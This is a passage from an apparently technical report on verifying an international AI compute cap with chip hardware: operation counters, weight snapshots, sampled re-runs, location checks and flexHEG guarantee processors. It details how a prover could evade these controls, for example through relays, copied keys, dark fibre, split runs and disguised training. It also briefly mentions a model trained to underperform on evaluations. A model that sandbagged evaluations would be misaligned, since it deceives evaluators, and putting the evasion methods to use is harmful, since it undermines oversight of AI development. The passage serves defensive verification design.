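Counting clock cycles requires much less trust. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) uses cycles for a licensing scheme because every AI chip can track them and they closely follow how long the chip has been in use. Its example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, or about six days at 2 GHz. A 56-bit counter can hold a year's cycles at that speed. Multiplying the cycle count by the most operations the chip can do per cycle gives an upper limit on its work, whatever the scheduler and matrix units report. The verifier still has to trust the clock's wiring and confirm that the chip has no extra matrix units, but a laboratory can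 check both on sampled chips.

A cycle counter has the drawback of counting idle capacity toward the prover's total. A chip that averages 40 percent of its peak speed appears to have done two and a half times its real work. The parties could set the cap in cycles by assuming that chips average 40 percent of peak speed, but a prover that reached 50 percent could do a quarter more computation under the same cap.

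Comparing a chip's meters with one another can expose some false counts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists memory traffic, traffic between chips and energy among the quantities a chip could meter. These checks are fairly coarse, however. Generating text takes few operations per byte read from memory, whereas training takes many. A counter that left out most of the operations in a training run could therefore produce readings typical of text generation. Petrie notes that a failed check must have a consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the chip's allowance.

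### What a count of operations misses

Two chips can report the same number of operations but have done very different amounts of useful work, partly because of number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the parties have to agree how much each format counts towards the cap. They also have to include integer arithmetic, which O'Gara and colleagues list separately as a fast way to multiply matrices. A module that monitored only the floating-point units would miss it. If the module keeps one count per format, the verifier can apply the agreed weights on its own computer. With five formats, the counters and adders take about 78,000 transistors. The circuit that decodes instructions then also has to be in the trusted base, because it could label 16-bit work as 4-bit.

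Sparsity, meaning zeros in the data, causes a similar problem. Some AI chips can skip half the multiplications when two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero. The same matrix multiplication then counts as either 1,024 operations or 512, depending on whether the skipped ones are included. Counting sparse instructions separately lets the parties apply either rule and adds about 16,000 transistors. To count zeros that follow no pattern, the module would have to inspect the numbers themselves, including model weights. A malicious module could then leak far more, and the correction hardly matters if the chip does the same work for a zero as for any other number.

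The module doesn't need to correct for wasted work. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, which can add about a third to the operations. Runs also crash and restart from an earlier point. The counter can't distinguish this repeated work from useful work, but the error only makes the total too high. The prover therefore has an incentive to explain the excess, and the verifier can check the evidence outside the module.

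The table adds up the costs for the example chip. The last two rows cover additions that the following sections rely on.

| What the module records | Circuitry added | What joins the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | About 1,300 transistors | The clock and its wiring |
| Matrix instructions | About 16,000 transistors | Matrix units, schedulers and any firmware that can change the count |
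| Instructions in five number formats | About 78,000 transistors in total | Instruction decoders |
| Sparse instructions | About 16,000 more transistors | The signal that marks an instruction as sparse |
| A label for each job | About 1,500 transistors | Nothing more, because the module doesn't check the label |
| Which chips work together | Encryption on every fast link | The links and the keys of the other chips |

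### Attributing operations to one training run

Even perfect counts would not be enough to enforce the cap on a single training run. The prover's two million chips can do $6.3 \times 10^{28}$ operations a year, which is 63 times the cap. The totals look the same whether the chips did one forbidden run or many permitted ones.

The simplest remedy is to have the prover label each job before it starts by giving the module a hash of the job's description, which the module logs beside the count. This commits the prover to a description but doesn't show that the description is true, and the prover could still give two halves of one run different labels.

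To catch that, the module would have to identify which chips exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that authenticate one another and encrypt the traffic between them, so that a chip without the right key cannot join the group. The H100 has encryption circuits for its connection to the host computer, but the faster links between AI chips would probably need their own circuits. Those links carry 900 GB a second. An AES circuit that processes 16 bytes per cycle at 2 GHz handles 32 GB a second, so each chip would need at least 28 of them.

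The result would still be incomplete. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could link two groups that appear separate, passing between them only averaged gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model's weights. Methods that train one model over slow connections make this easier, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Attribution inside the module requires much more than counting does and can still miss a run that the prover has split up.

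### Accounting for chip-hours

The alternative is to make the prover explain what all its chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities. The verifier confirms that the registry is correct, partly by re-running some of the work, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

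For the compute cap, a forbidden run takes

$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 278 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

at full speed. Two million chips provide 17.5 billion chip-hours a year, so the run would fit into 1.6 percent of them. The verifier would have to account for more than 98 percent of the prover's hours to rule it out. A prover with 200,000 chips would be much easier to check, because the same run would take up 16 percent of its year.

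The prover can create spare hours by exaggerating how long its permitted work took. If its chips run at 50 percent of peak speed and it declares 40 percent, a fifth of the declared hours are spare. On two million chips, that leaves 3.5 billion hours, enough for six forbidden runs at the same 50 percent. Baker and colleagues propose looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, and they list estimating the best achievable speed as an open research problem. Power measurements can help, but the verifier would still be inferring the chip's activity from outside.

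An operation counter addresses this weakness. The verifier can compare the counted operations with the number that the declared jobs should have required, and faster work shows up as an unexplained surplus. The module needs only its count and the job label for this. The prover's computers can hold the full ledger, which lists the chips, times, code, data and resulting weights for each job.

### Weight snapshots

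*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early proposal for checking such declarations. Firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the prover's storage. The firmware keeps a hash of the copy for inspectors. The moments have to be random because the prover could otherwise swap in innocent weights just before each snapshot.

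The prover must then supply a training transcript that shows how the weights were produced. It contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved copies of the model. A snapshot from a chip that was supposedly answering queries should match the finished model that the prover declared. If the snapshot instead contains weights from an undeclared training run, no genuine transcript will fit the prover's declaration.

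A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. To catch a run of $10^{27}$ operations, the verifier would set the threshold at $5 \times 10^{26}$ and rely on snapshots from the second half, which lasts 58 days on 100,000 chips. Those chips are 5 percent of the prover's total. If each takes $f$ snapshots a day on average, a random sample of $s$ chips includes at least one incriminating snapshot with probability

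$$P = 1 - \left(1 - 0.05\left(1 - e^{-58f}\right)\right)^s.$$

Shavit's example rate is one snapshot per chip every ten days, or $f = 0.1$. Nearly every chip in the run then holds an incriminating snapshot, so 59 inspections are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding one, as in the search for falsified modules. But 100,000 chips would take 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. Chips that train a model together often have to wait for one another, so if each snapshot froze the run for a second, the run would lose about 12 percent of its time. One snapshot every 50 days looks like a better rate, because it cuts the loss to about 2 percent and raises the number of inspections only to 86.

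Catching smaller runs takes far more inspections. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about $10^{25}$ operations anywhere among ten million chips would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

Snapshots greatly enlarge the trusted base because the firmware has to stop the chip, find the weights and read them. The firmware therefore handles the secrets that the prover most wants to protect. Shavit also had no easy way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. A treaty module can avoid most of these problems by logging only counts and job labels, provided the verifier has another way to check the declarations.

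### Re-running a sample of declared work

That test is to repeat some of the work. The prover first commits to its ledger, and the verifier then picks random pieces to check. For a training job, a trusted cluster (a small data centre that both sides have secured) loads a saved copy of the model, repeats the training up to the next saved copy, and compares the two results. They won't match exactly because hardware noise makes repeated runs diverge, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance.

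Suppose the prover hides the forbidden run by declaring its 278 million chip-hours as text generation. A fraction $q = 0.016$ of the year's declared hours is then false. If a re-run exposes a false piece with probability $d$, the formula for sampling modules gives the chance of catching the prover with $k$ re-runs:

$$P = 1 - (1 - qd)^k.$$

With a perfect test, 188 re-runs give the verifier a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false piece. If the test catches only half of the false pieces, the verifier needs 377 re-runs. It must sample the pieces by chip-hour rather than by job. Otherwise, the prover could put all the false hours into one enormous job among thousands of small ones.

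If each piece covers 1,000 chip-hours, a cluster of 1,000 similar chips can finish 377 re-runs in 16 days. The re-runs use about 0.002 percent as much computing as the prover does in a year. The verifier may not trust the prover's type of chip, but emulating it on other hardware would be slow. One expert told Baker and colleagues to expect emulation to take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original run. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the prover's code to run on the verifier's own chips instead.

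If honest work fails the test once in a thousand times, 377 re-runs have a 31 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A single failure should therefore lead to further re-runs of the same job before anyone alleges a violation.

The formula's biggest weakness is $d$. The formula treats each re-run as a separate chance to catch the prover, but a prover that finds one reliable way to fool the test can use it for every false piece, in which case $d$ is zero and more sampling doesn't help. Researchers had already fooled the original version of this test, proof-of-learning, by the time Shavit wrote his paper, and he left a secure version as an open problem. Baker and colleagues still list tests for such forgeries among unsolved challenges.

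Committing to the training data and settings beforehand makes forgery harder, because the prover doesn't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. The job label in the module's log can serve as this commitment. Committing beforehand works less well for reinforcement learning, where a model may learn from data it generates during training. The verifier can also keep some tests secret until the prover has committed to a transcript.

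### Late detection and small overruns

Accounting detects a violation only after it has happened. A licensed allowance would not reliably stop a run at the cap either, because each chip counts only its own operations. An allowance of $10^{22}$ operations per chip would stop a run on 100,000 chips exactly at the cap, but the same run spread over two million chips would need only $5 \times 10^{20}$ operations from each, or less than six days' work. To stop a particular run at the cap, the chips would need a trustworthy shared total for that run, which would again require all the circuitry for attribution.

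The verifier also becomes less certain of catching small overruns. Suppose the prover declares a run of exactly $10^{27}$ operations, continues it for another 1 percent and disguises the extra 2.8 million chip-hours as other work. Only 0.016 percent of the prover's declared hours are false. The 377 re-runs that would probably expose a whole hidden run have a 3 percent chance of exposing this overrun. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take almost 19,000 re-runs, even with a perfect test.

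An overrun of 1 percent probably makes little difference to what a model can do. If the parties consider $10^{27}$ operations dangerous, they can set the legal limit somewhat lower to allow for uncertainty in the count. That margin will have to grow as the prover buys more chips, because the same percentage of unexplained hours will then be enough to hide a larger run. Baker and colleagues expect methods with wide margins of error to be suitable mainly early in an agreement, before chips become more plentiful and powerful models need less computation.

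## Checking where a chip is

Inspectors need to know which building to visit, and a prover that can move a chip to an undeclared site can tamper with its module unobserved. States that restrict chip exports also want to know whether a chip is still in the country they sold it to. The compute cap doesn't depend directly on location, because the module counts the same operations in any building. The module can support location checks with little more than the key it already holds, as long as the verifier takes the measurements.

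### Timing a reply

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the module a nonce and starts a timer. The module returns an answer that only it could have made from that nonce, and the landmark stops the timer. If the round trip takes $T$ and the module needs at least $t_m$ to answer, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

$$d \le \frac{v\,(T - t_m)}{2},$$

where $v$ is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 km per second for light in optical fibre.

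Suppose a data centre is 300 km from the landmark and the round trip takes 5.1 milliseconds, of which the module needs 0.1. The formula puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark. A direct fibre would account for three of the remaining five milliseconds. Detours and network equipment account for the other two, but the landmark measures only the total time, so each millisecond of this extra delay adds 100 km of uncertainty.

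The prover can delay a reply, but this only raises the upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, so it fails if the agreement requires proof that the chip is within 600 km. The prover can't make the reply arrive early, because the module can't answer a nonce it hasn't received and no signal travels faster than light. The method therefore shows only that a chip is no further away than the limit, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

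The limit holds only if $v$ is the fastest speed at which the prover's signals could travel. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km per second, so a chip at the end of a chain of microwave links could be 750 km away in the example. Many proposals use a less cautious figure. In the implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips*, landmarks time one another over the ordinary internet and fit a curve that covers about 95 percent of the observed distances for each delay. As an invented example, if 95 percent of machines that answer within five milliseconds were less than 350 km away, the landmark would report a limit of 350 km.

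IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which that plan builds on, warns that an adversary could beat such estimates with dark fibre, spare cable that carries nobody else's traffic. A state could easily do this, though a smuggler may not bother. A treaty should therefore use the physical limit and gain precision by placing landmarks closer to the chips.

### Relays and copied keys

If the prover moves a chip 2,000 km from its declared site and leaves an ordinary computer at that site to forward messages, the detour adds 20 milliseconds to the round trip. That raises the upper limit on the chip's distance by 2,000 km, so the prover gains nothing from the relay. This protection works only if the module itself produces every timed answer. Most AI chips can't run a network protocol, so the implementation plan has the server's main processor handle the connection, but allows it only to pass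 on messages that the AI chip has signed. If the main processor answered the timed messages itself after one signed greeting, the landmark would be timing that processor, and the AI chip could be anywhere.

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, tries to remove ordinary congestion from the measurement. It times the network path with plain pings, which don't prove identity, and treats the signing time as a separate component, probably under a millisecond. The verifier has to apply the distance limit to the total time. If it subtracted the ping time first, the prover could hide a 2,000 km relay by delaying its replies to the plain pings by 20 milliseconds.

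Someone who copied the key could defeat the method by having a computer at the declared site answer at once while the real chip ran elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that location checks need only a reliable identity, so they don't require the full FlexHEG system, which would enclose a monitoring processor with each AI chip. It adds that FlexHEG's stronger physical protection for the key would make the results much more trustworthy. The landmark locates the module rather than the chip. If the module is a separate part, the prover could leave it behind when the chip moves, so inspectors have to check that the two are still attached.

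### Separating the fast reply from the slow signature

Signing a nonce, the most obvious way to answer it, can take far longer than the signal's journey. Wenger and Hutter's smaller signing circuit takes about 1.4 seconds at 1 MHz. If the prover ran the module's clock 1 percent fast, the signature would be ready 14 milliseconds early, enough to make the chip seem 1,400 km closer than it is.

The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum solved this problem in 1993 with distance-bounding protocols, which time a trivial reply and leave the signature until afterwards:

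1. The module picks a string of secret random bits and sends a commitment to them.
2. The verifier sends random challenge bits one at a time. The module immediately answers each with 0 if it matches the corresponding secret bit and 1 if it doesn't. The verifier times each answer.
3. The module reveals its secret bits and signs everything that both sides sent. Nobody times this step.

A relay near the landmark has to answer before a distant module could have received the challenge. It can guess each bit, with a one in two chance of being right. It can also send the module made-up challenges in advance and learn the secret bits from the answers. But the module then signs the made-up challenges, and the verifier sees any that differ from the real ones. Either attack succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$ for $n$ bits, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$ for 128 bits.

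A treaty module could use a simpler version without the commitment. The commitment stops a dishonest module from choosing its secret bits after the exchange, but a prover that controlled the module's key could defeat the check anyway by placing a copy beside the landmark. The module could also exchange all 128 bits in one message, because an error of a few kilometres rarely matters at national scale. It would then need about 6,000 transistors to store the 128 challenge bits and 128 secret bits, plus a little control logic. It can derive the secret bits from its stored seed and sign the exchange as part of its next regular report, so the location check uses no extra signatures.

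Sending data over the connection can take longer than running the logic. On a serial link at a million bits a second, sending 128 bits each way takes 0.26 milliseconds. The verifier can subtract that time, but a prover that ran the link 10 percent fast would appear 2.6 km closer than it is. At 100 million bits a second, the same speedup would make it appear only 26 metres closer.

### Landmarks and maps on the verifier's side

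The rest of the work can stay outside the module. In the implementation plan, the landmarks calibrate the delays and repeat each measurement, typically 20 times, keeping the shortest. They then combine the distances into a region on a map. The verifier can replace the software or add landmarks without touching any of the prover's chips.

*Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes a test for web servers that shows how little the answering machine has to do. Three landmarks surround the claimed location. The server passes if, for at least one pair of landmarks, its two round-trip times satisfy

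$$t_1^2 + t_2^2 \le t_{12}^2,$$

where $t_{12}$ is the average round trip between the two landmarks. On a map, this means that the server lies inside the circle whose diameter joins them. If $t_{12}$ is 10 milliseconds and the server answers in 6 and 7, it passes, because 85 is less than 100. If the prover adds a millisecond to each answer, the sum rises to 113 and that pair rejects the claim. The weakness is again the comparison with ordinary internet speeds, since a private line could let a server outside the circle pass. Honest servers can also fail, because the edge of the network alone adds about 5 milliseconds, as much as 500 km of fibre.

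Location checks need few landmarks, and landmarks are cheap. The implementation plan cites a European study that located machines to within 100 km with 80 landmarks, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about $6 a year for each of the prover's two million chips.

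Landmarks are hard to place securely. One close to the prover's data centre is probably on the prover's territory, and whoever controls a landmark can report any times they like. The verifier could put landmarks in its embassies, or have inspectors seal one inside the data centre. A sealed landmark with a fast connection could show that a chip was within about 100 metres, since a microsecond of timing uncertainty corresponds to that distance.

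In some designs, the chip measures its own distance from a landmark. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a device could time a landmark's reply and report only that it is in an allowed area. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a supplier describes a security processor with a full networking stack that could make such measurements at every startup. Measuring on the chip improves privacy but adds a timer, the map and networking software to the trusted base. It also makes clock tampering useful again, because a prover that slows the module's oscillator tenfold makes the chip appear ten times closer to the landmark. A treaty would probably require the prover to declare its data centres anyway, so the extra privacy has little value.

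### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver is far more precise, with a typical error of 3 to 100 metres according to IAPS. It uses the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. If the receiver were inside the module, the parties would have to trust a radio, the circuits that pick out faint signals and the firmware that solves the equations. The signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, so the module would also need an antenna on the roof, connected by a cable that the prover controls. The radio is also a risk to the prover, because outsiders could use it to send hidden commands to a malicious module.

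A GPS location is also easy to fake. Civilian GPS signals have a public format and no signature, and IAPS reports that equipment costing about $200 can imitate them. IAPS finds that locating a chip by phone masts or Wi-Fi stations is similarly insecure, and the chip would typically need an antenna to receive their signals.

Galileo, the European satellite system, authenticates its navigation messages, and the implementation plan suggests using these signals near sensitive borders. Galileo's satellites attach a code to each message and release the key for checking it later, so a forger can't compute a valid code in time. The prover can still forward genuine messages, however. Suppose an antenna at the declared site feeds the signals through 2,000 km of fibre to a chip elsewhere. Every signal arrives 10 milliseconds late, the receiver treats the shared delay as an error in its own clock, and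 it calculates the antenna's position instead of its own. To notice the delay, the module would need a clock accurate to better than 10 milliseconds, but an ordinary crystal oscillator can drift that far in just over eight minutes.

The same relay makes a chip look further away when a landmark times the chip's reply. Landmark timing is therefore the safer method when the prover owns the building, even though it is cruder.

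### Inspections and sealed racks

Inspectors can check a chip's location without adding anything to the module, but they can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming it with an attestation from the chip while it is running. A verification module could provide that attestation.

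Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5 percent of the chips had left the country, 59 requests would probably include at least one of them, as in the sampling of modules. A cargo plane can cross most of the world in a day, so meeting the deadline is weak evidence on its own that a chip was in the country. The proposal would also require owners to use an established shipping company, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

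Sealing the racks would let inspectors visit less often, but staff would have to break the seals to repair chips. In a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, staff at a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to break a seal more than once a day. Cameras in tamper-indicating housings, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites, could record the repairs. Alternatively, the sealed landmark could time each module's reply after a repair, and inspectors would need to visit only when a module failed to answer.

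| Method | Added to the module | Precision | Likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a distant landmark | About 6,000 transistors | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Copy the key |
| Reply to a sealed landmark in the building | The same, with a faster connection | About 100 metres | Copy the key or tamper with the landmark |
| Satellite receiver | Radio, firmware and an outside antenna | 3 to 100 metres | Forward genuine signals from elsewhere |
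| Inspection | Nothing | One rack | Show replicas or move chips between visits |

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers software for checking where its chips are. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that customers could choose to install it and that it could indicate which country a chip was running in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the software estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate from Georgetown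 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that locating chips by communication delay is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

Anyone relying on Fleet Intelligence must trust Nvidia and, for older chips, the customer as well. According to Nvidia, an open-source program on the customer's server collects data and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. The chip signs measurements of its configuration with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On older Hopper chips, such as the H100, the service has no such proof that the chip is genuine, and the program collecting the data runs on a computer that the customer controls. Trusting Nvidia may suit American officials who are checking foreign customers, but in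 a treaty between the United States and a rival, the rival would be relying on an American company's keys and servers.

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of check for exported AI chips, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. A House committee approved it unanimously in March. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill.

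Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the bill's March text at length. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and it accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the owner's site. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch.

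What people would have to trust under the Act therefore depends on which measure the department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and timed signals as the options. Inspections require trust in the inspectors and the owner's records, statements require trust in the company's honesty, and timed signals require trust in the chip's key and the landmarks. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for periodic audits by moving chips beforehand. The objection is sound and applies equally to a treaty.

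In March, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia's decision to make customers use its own software makes the association's claim hard to defend for checks of which country a chip is in, though nobody has shown that the software would withstand attacks by a determined state.

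### Precision and offline chips

If the module has no positioning receiver, the verifier needs a landmark in or near neighbouring sites to tell them apart. If its nearest landmark could place chips only to within 50 km, the prover could move 100,000 of them to a secret building 30 km away and still pass every check. A sealed landmark at the declared site would expose the move, because the modules' replies would arrive too late.

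The verifier also can't check a chip that is switched off or disconnected. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing gives no information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Some data centres stay off the internet for security, and CAIS Action Fund suggests audits for these. A satellite receiver could in theory record its position while the module was offline, but the prover could use that time to feed it forwarded signals.

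For the compute cap, a chip that disconnects temporarily is a smaller problem than one that never reconnects. The module keeps counting while it is disconnected, so any hidden work appears in the next total. If the chip never reconnects, inspectors will know from the missing report that something is wrong, but not where to look. A satellite receiver would not help them find the chip, since it can't report its position while disconnected.

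## Classifying workloads inside the module

A module that only counts operations and answers location checks doesn't identify what the chip is computing. Under the compute cap, the prover labels its own jobs and could label a forbidden training run as text generation. The verifier can test the labels afterwards by re-running a sample of the work. A module that classified the work could check each label while the job was running, without showing the prover's code or data to anyone outside.

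The simplest question is whether a chip is training a model or doing inference (using a finished model to answer queries). An agreement might also call for checking which model the chip is running, or whether the developer ran a required evaluation, such as a test for dangerous abilities, before continuing to train.

### What the module has to read

Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so the two leave different physical signs. Measuring signals such as power draw and memory use a few times a second may be enough to tell them apart. For more certainty, the module has to inspect the kernels, the small programs that a server sends to its AI chips, or check whether the weights in the chip's memory change.

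A module could recognise a model by hashing its weights, which takes one pass over them. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a 128 GB/s connection to its server, so a module on that connection could read and hash the whole memory in about 0.6 seconds. Changing a single weight changes the hash, though, so the module could confirm that a chip was running an approved model but not recognise a forbidden model that someone had slightly altered.

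To confirm an evaluation, the module has to link a particular set of weights to the test questions and the model's answers. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the module also has to follow the traffic between them. Most of the data rates below are estimates from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

| What the module reads | What it can reveal | Rate per chip |
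|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature and similar readings | Whether the work resembles training | Under 100 bytes a second |
| Kernels | Which operations the server ordered | About 10 KB a second |
| Connection to the server and wider network | Training data, test questions and results | 128 GB a second |
| Fast links between chips | Which chips work on the same model | 900 GB a second |
| The chip's main memory | The weights and how they change | About 3,000 GB a second |

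### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would do all this with a separate processor, enclosed with the AI chip and its memory. This guarantee processor checks what goes in and out against agreed rules and signs the result. It can also stop the chip to enforce the rules.

The enclosure can contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break-in, they erase the module's keys and could also destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage. A cheaper enclosure would only show inspectors that someone had opened it. Petrie and Aarne think the cheaper kind is enough for verification, because a prover could hardly break into a large share of its modules without leaving traces. They also think state attackers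 can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and staff have to repair what is inside. One enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design than one around each chip, but staff would have to open it more often. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent per chip per year, a rack of 72 chips has a 28 percent chance of needing at least one replacement in a year.

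### Where the processor can go

The processor's position determines what it can read and who has to help build it.

| Position | What it reads directly | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip | Kernels, memory and the chip's internal state | The manufacturer has to help, and its designs are usually secret |
| In the memory beside the chip | Weights and intermediate results | Memory makers were still developing suitable processors in 2025 |
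| On the network card | Up to 100 GB a second of traffic with other servers | Misses the fast links between neighbouring chips |
| On the server's management card | Readings such as power use | The data don't pass through it, so the prover can more easily feed it false ones |

Nvidia reportedly already puts 10 to 40 small processors on each AI chip, and new firmware might turn one of them into a guarantee processor. This would be quick to do, but because the design is secret, an outside inspector would have trouble confirming what it does.

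Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, because a third party could replace it without redesigning the AI chip. If every route into the enclosure passed through the guarantee processor, the processor could treat the AI chip as a black box. But a network card can read the AI chip's memory only through other components, and a sophisticated prover might falsify the data they pass on. Petrie and Aarne leave open how difficult that would be.

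FlexHEG's proponents wanted it to be ready for large data centres by 2027. However, they estimated that AI chips with a built-in flexHEG processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer started work on them.

### Recording a computation and checking it

The most ambitious version builds a compute graph, a record of every operation and of the data each one used. It works in five steps:

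1. The server declares each operation to the guarantee processor, for example that the chip will multiply two blocks of numbers and store the result in a third.
2. The processor repeats a random share of the operations and compares its results with those in the chip's memory.
3. When data leave for another chip, the processor attaches a cryptographic code so that the next guarantee processor knows where they came from.
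4. The processors join the declared operations into a graph that traces how each result came about.
5. A program checks the graph against the rules, and the processor signs the answer.

Petrie and Aarne want the processor to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It could then repeat about one operation in 192. If the prover falsified 574 operations, the processor would have a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. Disguising a whole training run would require falsifying far more. The calculation depends on the processor reading the chip's true memory, which a network card can't guarantee.

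Enforcing the compute cap requires only a summary of the graph. Each guarantee processor keeps a table of the chips that contributed to its current data and how many operations each has done. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a single total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. The table makes it possible to attribute operations to a training run, which a counter alone cannot do.

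The table takes 28 bytes per chip, or 2.8 MB for a run on 100,000 chips. Storing it in SRAM takes about 134 million transistors in every module. The processors also have to account for outside data, since a file of supposed training data could contain the results of earlier computation. They can hash each file and require an auditor to vouch for it, or to confirm that it existed some months earlier. If the chips stopped every run at $10^{26}$ operations and outside data had to be three months old, a prover would need ten runs to reach the cap of $10^{27}$, and the nine waits between them would total 27 months.

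The full graph is much larger. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten kernels a second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe. The 116-day run would then produce 100 GB per chip, or 10,000 TB in all. Ten kernels a second looks low, because a kernel usually finishes within a few milliseconds. At a thousand a second, the record would be a hundred times larger unless the processors compressed it. The processors would therefore have to divide the checking among themselves and discard most of the detail as they went.

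Some rules are also hard to state precisely enough for a program to check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a search for software flaws, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The module could also certify a model's score on an evaluation while keeping the model secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the developer, but the score would be misleading if the developer had trained the model to do badly on such tests.

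### How accurate classifiers are

A module could infer the type of work from its physical signs, without using the compute graph. Rahman and Tajdari tested this on nine Nvidia chip models in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, using nine standard readings taken once a second. None of the readings included the AI model's weights or data.

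They also disguised training as other work. When a type of disguise was missing from its training data, the classifier was right 95.2 percent of the time on average. That figure excludes disguises by an attacker who had studied the classifier, of which it caught between 43 and 87 percent. When training ran on several chips at once, it caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised cases, which is encouraging for the compute cap because a forbidden run needs thousands of chips.

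False alarms are a bigger problem at this scale. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the 30-second samples that contained no training. If two million chips were all doing permitted inference, it would flag about 61,000 of them in any half-minute. Combining samples over a day would help, but some permitted work probably resembles training all day. A module that stopped the chip at every alarm would be unusable, so an alarm should lead to a re-run of the job.

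All these results assume that the readings are genuine. The prover's software normally collects them and could fake them, so Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant readings, signed reports and a check that nobody has replaced the classifier. Existing hardware offers some of this. Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts the work on a chip and signs a record of the software it loaded. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes such features as insufficient against well-resourced adversaries.

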